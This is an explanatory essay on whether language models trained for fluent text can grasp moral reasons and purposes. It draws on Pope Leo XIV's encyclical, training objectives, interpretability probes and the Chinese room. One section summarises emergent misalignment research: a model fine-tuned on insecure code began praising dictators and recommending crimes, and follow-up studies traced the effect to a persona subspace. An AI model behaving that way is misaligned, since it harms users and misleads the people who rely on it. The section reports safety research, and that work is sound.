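# Whether language models trained for fluent text can grasp moral reasons and purposes

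## The claim, and how language models are trained

A language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, can argue about euthanasia or explain what a speed limit is for, mostly in good prose. Many critics argue that because training optimises a model to produce coherent text efficiently, the model has no grasp of what is right or what things are for. Here, to grasp something means to understand why it is right, or what it is for, and to apply that understanding to new cases.

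A prominent recent statement is the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, a teaching letter on AI published on 25 May 2026. In paragraph 99, which Haggstrom quotes in full in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, Leo denies that AI systems have experiences, bodies, joy, pain or a moral conscience. He writes that they do not judge good and evil or "grasp the ultimate meaning of situations". They may simulate empathy, he says, but "they do not understand what they produce", because they lack "the affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people become wise. He calls their learning "a form of statistical adaptation based on data and feedback" and contrasts it with the growth of a person who lives through choices, mistakes and forgiveness.

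One paragraph earlier, in paragraph 98, Leo is much less certain, and warns that anything one says about AI may soon be out of date. He writes that developers cultivate these systems more than they build them, and that the systems' "internal representations and computational processes" remain "at present, unknown". If nobody knows what a system represents internally, it is unclear how anyone knows that it fails to grasp what a situation means.

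The mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the two paragraphs in tension, though perhaps not in full contradiction, and that seems right. They fit together if the denials in paragraph 99 rest on something other than the internals. Nobody has to inspect a network to know that it has no body and no childhood. If understanding requires a life of that kind, the matter is closed, whatever researchers later find inside. But then everything hangs on the "if", and Leo does not argue for it. The Catholic philosopher Joshua Hochschild makes this complaint in *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment*, a commentary for the National Catholic Register. He lists three kinds of reason that Leo could have given:

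- Church doctrine, on which God creates each human soul directly.
- The philosophical view that a human being is an irreducible whole, with a mind able to conceive universals that go beyond any physical instance.
- Common sense, on which a camera does not really see colour, so a program that strings words together does not really think.

If either of the first two arguments were sound, not knowing the models' internals would not matter. The appeal to common sense is weaker, and Hochschild concedes that it cannot settle much when people's common sense differs.

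Another way to reconcile the paragraphs is to read Leo, as Levin does in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, as denying that current AI is conscious but leaving open the possibility that later systems could be. On that reading, the warning about statements going out of date also covers paragraph 99. But paragraph 99 also becomes harder to defend, because a claim about what the systems of 2026 lack needs evidence about those systems, and Leo admits in paragraph 98 that people have rather little of it.

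In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah told the audience at the Vatican launch that his team keeps finding internal states in language models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he does not know what this means. His company sells language models, and he opened by warning about the incentives that come with that. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports structured representations of moral concerns inside one family of open models, OLMo, so it is a little too strong to call what happens inside these models unknown.

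Secular critics reach much the same conclusion without mentioning the soul. Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, write that AI "prioritizes coherence over intelligibility". They argue that models work from correlations and optimise for "accuracy, efficiency, and fluency", which erodes common sense and interpretive depth. They conclude that models may beat people on benchmarks and still fail basic tests of moral reasoning. They do not name the tests, and their main worry is political, about who gets to choose what AI optimises. Their inclusion of accuracy also fits poorly with their claim about coherence, because a coherent text can be wrong, so a system that optimises for accuracy optimises for more than coherence.

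Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop the idea further in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describing text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each word or word-part is a point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next points, and a sampling rule picks one. A different sampling rule changes the walk, and a larger model estimates the probabilities better, but in their view neither directs the process toward truth. The process "optimizes for distributional fit, not for correctness with respect to the world". They list seven differences between human and machine judgement, including motivation and value. They argue that a model makes another probabilistic prediction where a person would judge what matters.

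The picture of the walk is accurate, but it omits how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is where any grasp of moral reasons would have to be. A person dictating a letter also produces one word after another, and an observer could in principle put a probability on each. That description would be true, but the observer couldn't tell from it whether the person understood the letter.

### How developers make a language model

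A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed list. The splitting is mechanical and can go wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of "therapist" being split into "the rapist".

The first stage of training is next-token prediction, which developers also call pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token in its list as the one that might come next. The training program then takes the token that really did come next and computes a penalty:

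penalty = −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

Suppose the text runs "The jury found her not" and the next token is "guilty". A model that gave "guilty" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.11, while one that gave it a probability of 0.1 gets a penalty of about 2.3. The program changes the model's adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this across an enormous body of text. The average penalty is this stage's training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the model to raise or lower.

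This training produces a base model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical uses. A base model that receives a question may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. So developers train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but now the tokens are those of a helpful answer.

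Preference tuning follows. In the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the model writes several answers to one prompt and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to raise this objective:

reward model's score − a penalty for drifting from the model as it was before this stage

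*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) puts the number of ranked comparisons in the thousands. It also describes a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, in which developers skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Some developers use a language model as the judge instead of people. Tuning on ranked comparisons can have a large effect. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early set of models that OpenAI tuned with such comparisons, to those of much bigger base models.

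Moral verdicts can enter training at this stage. If the judges mark down an answer that helps someone cheat a flatmate, the score reflects their disapproval but not their reasons, because a bare comparison records only which answer won, not why or by how much.

Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model attempts a problem many times, a program, not a person, checks each attempt (for example, whether the code passes its tests or the final number is correct), and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who train models for reasoning, or for work as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, often skip preference tuning entirely. The book also stresses that this method can only strengthen attempts that the model already sometimes makes. Few moral questions have an answer that a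 program can check, so this stage probably touches morality only indirectly. It has more to do with purposes, at least in a thin sense, since code passes only if it does what the tests require.

None of these objectives contains a term for coherence or for efficiency. The two words can still describe something at each stage, but not the same thing:

| Stage | What training changes | What "coherence" could mean | What "efficiency" could mean |
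| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next-token prediction | Lowers the average penalty on the next token | A by-product. Most human writing hangs together, but a garbled forum post counts too, and the model has to predict the garbling | Compression. A lower penalty means that the model could encode the same text in fewer bits |
| Preference tuning | Raises a judge's score for whole answers | One quality among several that judges tend to like | Brevity, where judges like it |
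| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Raises the share of attempts that pass | Nothing, unless developers add a check for readable text | Fewer tokens per solved problem, if developers charge for length |

"Efficiency" might also mean cheap computing. The companies that pay for computing care a great deal about its cost, but although cost constrains how they train and run models, the training does not reward models for keeping it low.

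The slogan is therefore imprecise, but correcting it weakens the critics' argument less than it may seem to. They can replace "coherent text" with "text that people would probably have written, that judges prefer and that passes tests" and make the same argument, since that list doesn't include moral truth either.

### The argument in four steps

No one critic gives the whole argument in order. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

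1. Developers optimise language models for fluent text.
2. A system's training objective limits what the system can grasp.
3. A language model's symbols have no connection to the world or to purposes.
4. So a language model grasps neither morality nor purpose.

Step 1 is roughly true, with "fluent text" as shorthand for the three objectives in the table.

Step 2 requires the limit set by the training objective to fall short of moral reasons and purposes, which is a stronger claim than the easily granted one that the objective sets some limit. On this claim, a model could become as good as you like at predicting what people write about promises, and at giving answers that people approve of, and still not grasp why anyone should keep a promise. Critics often support this by pointing out how simple the training task is. Haggstrom says it is a fallacy to infer "this system has no intelligence"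 from "this system consists of very simple parts", and gives the human brain, which consists of particles bumping into one another, as a counterexample. He allows that Leo can reject the counterexample, since Leo holds that people also have immortal souls. A critic who thinks that brains are entirely physical can't reject it on those grounds. However, the counterexample only blocks the inference and is not evidence that any language model understands anything.

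An experiment also gives reason to doubt that a training objective alone determines what a model can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes work called OctoThinker, in which researchers applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to two families of models. Qwen models improved strongly at reasoning, while Llama models did not improve at all. The guide attributes the difference to the text developers had used in an intermediate stage of training, which for Qwen was rich in worked reasoning. The experiment concerned reasoning rather than morality, but the general lesson about training objectives applies to both.

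Step 3 is a separate argument. It comes from older puzzles, such as John Searle's Chinese room, about whether a system that only manipulates symbols can mean anything by them. It does not depend on fluency being the training objective so, if it is sound, it applies equally to a model that developers train on text for honesty or kindness. The conclusion depends on step 2 alone if step 3 fails.

Two claims about training tend to get confused. The exclusion claim is that training a model to produce fluent text makes it impossible for the model to grasp morality or purpose. The no-guarantee claim is that such training does not ensure that the model will grasp them. The no-guarantee claim is easy to establish, because a program that only counts which word tends to follow which can also lower the next-token penalty, and nobody credits it with moral insight. The exclusion claim is much stronger,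 since a single model that came to grasp one moral reason through this kind of training would refute it.

Critics sometimes shift, even within a page, between saying that this training does not guarantee understanding and saying that it rules understanding out. Leo denies a guarantee when he writes that statistical adaptation "does not imply inner growth". His statement that the systems do not understand what they produce goes further, because it judges the systems themselves. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), an earlier note on AI from two Church offices, also shifts. In one paragraph it confines AI to a "logical-mathematical framework" with "inherent limitations", which seems to rule understanding out. In the next it says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves room for a future system that can. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more consistent and come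 close to ruling understanding out entirely. They write that scale "is not a bridge from linguistic automation to cognition".

The difference matters because step 4 is a flat denial, and only the exclusion claim supports one from facts about training alone. Medical school does not guarantee good judgement at the bedside, yet many doctors have it. Someone who holds only the no-guarantee claim may still be right that today's models grasp nothing moral, but has to show it by testing how the models handle new cases or by examining what happens inside them.

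## Whether a training objective limits what a model can learn

Step 2 of the argument holds that the training objective puts moral reasons and purposes out of a language model's reach. For next-token prediction, one can check this against the penalty on each token, which researchers usually call the loss. For a whole passage, as *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) sets out, the losses add up (p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token):

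loss = −[ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + ln p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) + …]

A passage might read "Dan promised to drive his sister to her exam. He woke up in time, couldn't be bothered, and she missed it. What he did was", with "wrong" as the next word. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.51 on that word, compared with about 2.30 for a model that gives it 0.1.

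The formula doesn't include how a model arrives at 0.6. One model might get there from word counts, because "promised" and "missed" often come shortly before a word of blame. Another might represent that Dan's sister relied on him because he had told her she could, and that his excuse was weak. Both models have the same loss on this word. The objective rewards any internal state that helps with the prediction, whether a moral concept or a word-frequency shortcut, so it neither prevents a model from grasping moral reasons nor ensures that it will.

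Other passages can separate the two models. Suppose Dan missed the exam run because he stopped to pull a stranger out of a burning car. The word counts still favour "wrong", but the writer probably chose something kinder, so the model that relies on counts has the higher loss. Next-token prediction therefore penalises crude shortcuts, at least where the training text contains cases in which they fail. But it rewards predicting the verdict the writer gave, which may not be the right one. If the writer thinks promises to sisters don't count, a model that predicts "fine" will have the lowest loss.

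### What models are for, and what they mean

People often put step 1, that developers optimise models for fluent text, more bluntly by saying that a language model is just a next-token predictor. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the word "just". They argue that anyone who insists on the lowest level of description has no reason to stop at tokens, since the model is only doing linear algebra and could be called a number cruncher. Nobody calls it that, because developers adjusted the numbers to predict tokens, which makes prediction the function of the arithmetic.

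They argue that by the same reasoning, language models have a purpose beyond prediction. On their view, a new use changes what a thing is for only when its makers also redesign it for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. People everywhere use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have changed the basic product to lubricate better, so they consider it still a water displacer. Developers tune language models to answer questions and give advice, so on this view the models' purpose has changed as Play-Doh's did.

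This seems right about chatbots, but it depends entirely on their later training. A base model trained only to predict the next token would still be like WD-40. Even if a chatbot's function is to give advice, it may not understand that advice, and Grzankowski and colleagues deliberately leave open whether models are sensitive to meaning. *Are language models rational?* (2024) goes further and suggests that tuning a model for truthfulness could make truth a standard of correctness for its internal states. This idea belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories that tie meaning to function.

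Their second argument is that next-token prediction doesn't explain why models differ in what they can do. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, but only the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s. They compare this description of models to the "gene's eye view" in biology, which holds that natural selection acts only on genes. That view explains how traits pass down the generations, but not how whole genomes and organisms work. Similarly, they argue, a model produces text token by token, but the text makes sense because the model has also learned a network of relations among tokens.

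Grzankowski and colleagues add that reinforcement learning and evolution share a mathematical form, since a response that succeeds becomes more likely just as a trait that helps its carriers becomes more common. The comparison fits the later stages of training better than next-token prediction, where the program supplies the right answer every time. They report no experiment of their own and infer the learned structure mainly from the way models draw on many earlier tokens at once.

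Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, challenge step 2 more directly. They favour conceptual role theory, on which a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Their example is the postage stamp, which is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only as a barcode, and nobody who knows the word has considered every possible stamp. If meaning consists in such relations, one can find out what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its objective, architecture or training data.

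They argue that predicting text should produce the right relations because people's concepts produced the text, and learning often works backwards from traces to causes. For example, one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. Mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single series of measurements. AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its training data contained no zinc ions.

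For promising, the relations would include the facts that the person you promised can release you, an emergency can excuse you, and you may still owe an apology afterwards. On conceptual role theory, a model whose internal states fit together in this way has a good part of the concept. Philosophers who think meaning needs contact with the world will say it has much less, and a theory that ties meaning to a system's history would make the training data relevant again. On any theory that makes meaning depend partly on what happens inside the system, the training objective alone can't establish whether a model has moral concepts. Piantadosi and Hill call the question empirical and claim only partial success for the models of 2022.

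### The comparison with evolution

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that step 2 mistakenly infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, even though truth is not the goal of next-token prediction. They point out that humans are partly products of a process that maximises inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of one's genes survive, including through relatives), yet we track the truth in some domains, some of the time.

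Natural selection favoured reproduction, but it produced people who keep promises to the dead and argue about whether it is wrong to have children. If a selection process could produce only minds that grasp what it selects for, people could not grasp moral reasons.

However, the comparison with evolution is weak evidence about language models. Selection for reproduction also produced tapeworms, which don't reason morally, so the comparison shows that an indifferent process can lead to moral reasoning, but not how often it does. Natural selection also shaped moral beliefs only indirectly, by producing brains that learned over many years among other people, who got hurt, lost their tempers and demanded explanations. Training adjusts a model's parameters on text, and nothing in next-token prediction corresponds to an experience such as waiting at the kerb for a brother who doesn't come. Someone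 who thinks, like Pope Leo, that moral understanding requires a life with such experiences can accept the evolutionary account and still conclude that language models lack that understanding.

Moral reasoning may also have helped people to reproduce. If people who could justify themselves to their neighbours made better partners and allies, then selection favoured moral reasoning fairly directly. For a language model, the corresponding question is how much grasping moral reasons lowers the training loss. A model has the advantage of training on a huge number of other people's arguments, which the first moral reasoners lacked, but this text also lets it copy moral verdicts without learning the reasons for them.

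### Cheap shortcuts

The critics' best reply is that the training objective steers models away from grasping moral reasons, even if it doesn't make grasping them impossible. An invented example shows why this is plausible. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 passages about a broken promise the writer condemns it, and in the other five the writer accepts an excuse. A model that gives condemnation and acceptance even odds has an average loss of 0.69 on the verdict. A model that ignores the excuses and always gives condemnation a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.20. To remove the remaining 0.20, a model would have to understand excuses well enough to be certain every time. The crude pattern therefore achieves more than two thirds of the possible reduction, and it is far easier to learn. Understanding excuses would bring only a small further reduction on a single word, and the model can reduce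 its loss in countless other ways during training, such as by better predicting commas, surnames and football scores.

This calculation shows that a model can have a low loss and still handle excuses very badly. Training may nevertheless teach it more than the shortcut, because small gains add up over an enormous body of text.

Training can also miss a good solution that the model could express. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) accepts that next-token predictors can in principle express any distribution over text, but presents a straightforward task on which training fails to find a good predictor. It traces the failure to the training procedure, in which the model always receives the true earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. The task is a deliberately minimal counterexample, so it shows that such failures can happen but not how common they are in moral matters.

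Objectives also affect what a model represents. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) found that this is true even of the objective of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its objective is to store text compactly, regardless of meaning, so it may build "rung" and "runnels" out of the token "run". The researchers passed English fiction through RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, and mapped its internal states for "run". Among the senses of running, they found separate clusters for "rung" and "runnels". In another example, ChatGPT explained the archaic word "besperple" (to bespatter) as the prefix "bes" plus "perple", when the real prefix is "be", apparently because its tokens divide the word after "bes".

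Zimmerman and colleagues argue that training objectives are among the main forces that shape a model's cognition, and that the heavy emphasis on plausible language makes models fluent but unreliable. They describe much of this as conjecture, and they interpreted the clusters in their maps by eye. The maps also show how much meaning a model can pick up from predicting words. For "bank", the maps separate rivers from money and, within money, the building from the institution.

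The critics are right that training objectives shape what models represent. This makes moral grasp less likely than an optimist might assume, but far from impossible, and researchers can investigate how much a particular model relies on shortcuts.

### Looking inside the models

In an early demonstration from 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on lists of moves in the game Othello. The model received no picture or description of the board, and tracking the board was not part of its training objective. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. When they edited the activations to alter the position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit. Nanda and colleagues then found a simpler way to read the board, which treats each piece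 as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. Othello is an easy case, however, because the position determines which moves are legal, so tracking it helps with every prediction, while tracking moral reasons helps less consistently in predicting moral text.

To read the board, the researchers used a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict a property from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it, and sometimes the probe has learned to detect something else. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, with accuracy above 80% on statements without negations. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the tests included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues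 (2026) found a similar weakness in newer probes for lying. They tested eight on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed.

Researchers can help test whether a model uses a representation by changing it in the activations and checking how the output changes. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If researchers change its representation of "People" from plural to singular and it now predicts "is", then the model was using that representation to choose the verb. The test works well for grammar because everyone knows how the output should change. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this is much harder to specify for beliefs, since a true belief is equally useful for informing someone and for deceiving them. Moral concepts present the same difficulty.

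*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to seven base models and their seven tuned versions, drawn from four families and ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The study used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, the researchers took about 200 short scenarios, averaged the model's activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for scenarios of other kinds. This gave them a direction in the model's activation space to represent each concern. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without giving the model the labels.

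In all seven base models, each of the five directions separated posts with the relevant moral concern from posts about breaches of mere social convention. This is the most direct evidence against step 2 so far, because these models had not yet gone through preference tuning. Next-token prediction alone had produced distinct representations of different moral concerns. The separation was often modest. In the weakest cases, a direction ranked a relevant post above an irrelevant one only slightly more often than chance. Later tuning strengthened the representation of care in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and weakened all five representations in a Qwen model of similar size.

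Yu and colleagues added varying amounts of each direction to a model's activations while it filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. Adding moral directions also shifted answers about political ideology, in ways that fit what psychologists find in people. The directions therefore influence what models say about morality. But the questionnaire didn't test how models act, and a model could respond this way if it had learned only how people who value loyalty tend to talk.

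*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found distinct but related directions in its OLMo models too, including a direction for liberty. The moral directions were about twenty times as similar to one another as comparable non-moral directions were (0.26 against 0.013, where 1 would mean identical). Moral foundations theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The study found no sign of these groups, but its test was too weak to rule them out. It attributes the structure it did find to the statistics of the training text, an explanation that fits the critics' view.

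### Moral machinery or machinery for judging

A direction or component that changes a model's moral answers may not be specific to morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested for this with pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs concern prudence, manners, taste or evidence. In one about manners, someone greets or avoids the host at a party. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 passed, including a set that does not concern anyone's conduct. The researchers then gave 14 models the phrases, followed by "is morally" or "is", and measured how strongly each model preferred approving words for the better version.

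In each model, the researchers had already selected ten attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, because these heads seemed to drive moral answers. To measure a head's effect, they copied its output from one version of a phrase into the other and recorded how much the answer changed. The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral pairs as on pairs about manners, prudence and other topics. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

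When the researchers removed the attention heads, the difference the models made between acceptable and unacceptable conduct in ETHICS, a published set of everyday moral scenarios, shrank by 37 to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. But the models use the same parts to evaluate cruelty and rudeness.

The study also shows that being able to decode information from part of a model doesn't mean the model uses it there. From the output of the ten heads, a classifier could tell which standard a phrase involved (moral, prudential and so on) 83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. It did just as well with ten heads chosen at random, which contribute almost nothing to the verdict.

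The researchers also examined "features", patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations, and these did worse. Many that had seemed to detect moral content were mostly detecting the word "morally". A phrase about the harvest after steady rain, followed by "is morally", activated them almost as strongly as a phrase about cruelty.

The models held some specifically moral information. When completing "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human raters for 81 to 92% of prompts. But when Liga and colleagues removed the direction that carried this information, the preference for the better moral option fell by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. Their study used fairly small models and one-word verdicts on short phrases, so the results may differ for larger models in conversation.

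A model that uses the same components for moral and non-moral text may still grasp morality. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether people have a separate moral capacity or use one general capacity to judge all conduct, and nobody takes the second view to mean that people have no morals. Finding shared components does make it risky to call a component "moral" because it responds to moral text.

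### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found another line of evidence by accident when they took a model already tuned to behave well and trained it further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It did so in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

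After a model was trained to slip security holes into programs, it also praised a tyrant. If it contained only separate word patterns for separate topics, this training should have produced bad code and little else, so something inside the model connects the two behaviors. The code itself can't be the whole connection, because it was nearly identical in the harmless version of the training data.

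Nadaf looked for the connection in one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed this shared pattern from the activations throughout a run of harmful training, and the rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless-speaker pattern to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

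The two interventions are strong, but removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it may have blocked more than the spread. Nadaf also did not find the original difference when repeating the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. With the insecure versions, 1.8 to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% with the educational versions.

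In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that bad behavior spreads from harmful training examples to whatever the model already represents as similar, and they reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful examples in the original model's activations. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and training data. Recasting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the effect by about half on average, even though the content was unchanged. The relationship with distance did not appear when they prompted a model to play an evil character.

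*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the explanation contested and notes that the measured rates shift substantially with the choice of judge and threshold. However, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work in which the broadly harmful solution was more stable than the narrow one and had a lower loss. This bears on the argument about shortcuts, because the general pattern was the easier one to learn in this case.

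A general pattern can still be shallow. Fiction has many villains who are bad in every way, and a model that had learned this character type could extend it from code to politics without representing who gets hurt when a shop's website leaks its customers' passwords.

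## Whether a language model's words refer to anything

Step 3 of the argument is that a language model's symbols have no connection to the world or to purposes. A chatbot may write "It would be cruel to leave the dog in the car", but on this view the sentence is about a dog, or about cruelty, only for the person who reads it. Critics usually defend this step with one of three thought experiments. These have different conclusions, although people often treat them as versions of one argument.

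### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The people outside take these for the answers of a fluent speaker, but he understands none of it. Since the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers. He still thought machines could think, because he considered the brain a machine, with causal powers that nothing gets just by running a program.

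Searle discussed several replies in the same paper:

- The man is only one part, like a computer's processor, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work in his head, and would still understand no Chinese.
- A robot with cameras and arms that ran the program would understand, because it would deal with the things that the words stand for. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach the man as yet more symbols.
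- A program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand. Searle imagined the man copying the firings with water pipes and valves, still without understanding.
- People credit each other with understanding because of how they behave, so they should do the same for a machine. Searle answered that he was asking what understanding is, not how to recognise it.

The reply that the whole system understands Chinese seems the strongest. In his answer, Searle assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing that goes on inside him does, which is the point in dispute. In a language model, the chips do the man's job, and nobody expects them to understand anything. But the reply gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

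In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system itself and doesn't depend on the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He illustrated it with someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed tying symbols to what the system senses. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Searle was asking about understanding and took his argument to cover every computer program, while Harnad was asking about meaning, and only in systems that work with symbols.

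The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment called the octopus test in 2020. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It chats convincingly, but it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller wanted to show that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. They also predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked about something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

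That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways may never notice the switch. That leaves the intuition that the octopus's messages mean nothing in themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no strong intuition either way. They suggest that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what kind of world produces such messages, as scientists did about things too small to see, though they admit there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

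An experiment by Patel and Pavlick bears on Harnad's dictionary. They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, small grids of 0s containing a single 1, plus a few examples that named the direction of the 1. After examples of north and east only, the model could name south and west. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual directions no longer applied. The model had apparently learned from text how directions relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to apply those relations to the grids. But a grid of 0s and 1s is itself text, and the result doesn't show that "north" referred to anything before the researchers supplied the examples.

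### Meaning that depends on function

Getting beyond intuitions requires a theory of what makes a state of a brain or a network be about something. Carrying information is not enough. Every effect carries information about its cause, as smoke does about fire, but hardly any effects represent anything. Unlike smoke, a thought can also be mistaken.

Teleosemantics adds function to deal with this. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is their function, and a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Frogs have a brain state that responds to small dark moving things and triggers a snap of the tongue, and they have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies. The state therefore represents flies, and when a frog snaps at a speck of dirt, the state misrepresents the dirt as a fly. Learning can also give a state its function, as natural selection does, which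 is how the theory might apply to a language model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière, whose paper appeared in its final form in February 2026, make that application. They call their version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with | Does it answer Harnad's question? |
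| --- | --- | --- |
| Referential | Dogs | Yes, this is the connection he asked about |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements in the same system | No, something must still connect the images with dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | No, this is the merry-go-round itself |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" | No, that person's meaning needs a connection of its own |
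| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge | No, the stored facts need one too |

So only referential grounding matters here, and Harnad's solution falls short because a camera gives the system more internal states without explaining how any of them comes to be about the world. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license. Piantadosi and Hill would extend the exception to many ordinary words, because they hold that relations among concepts supply much of those words' meaning.

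On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

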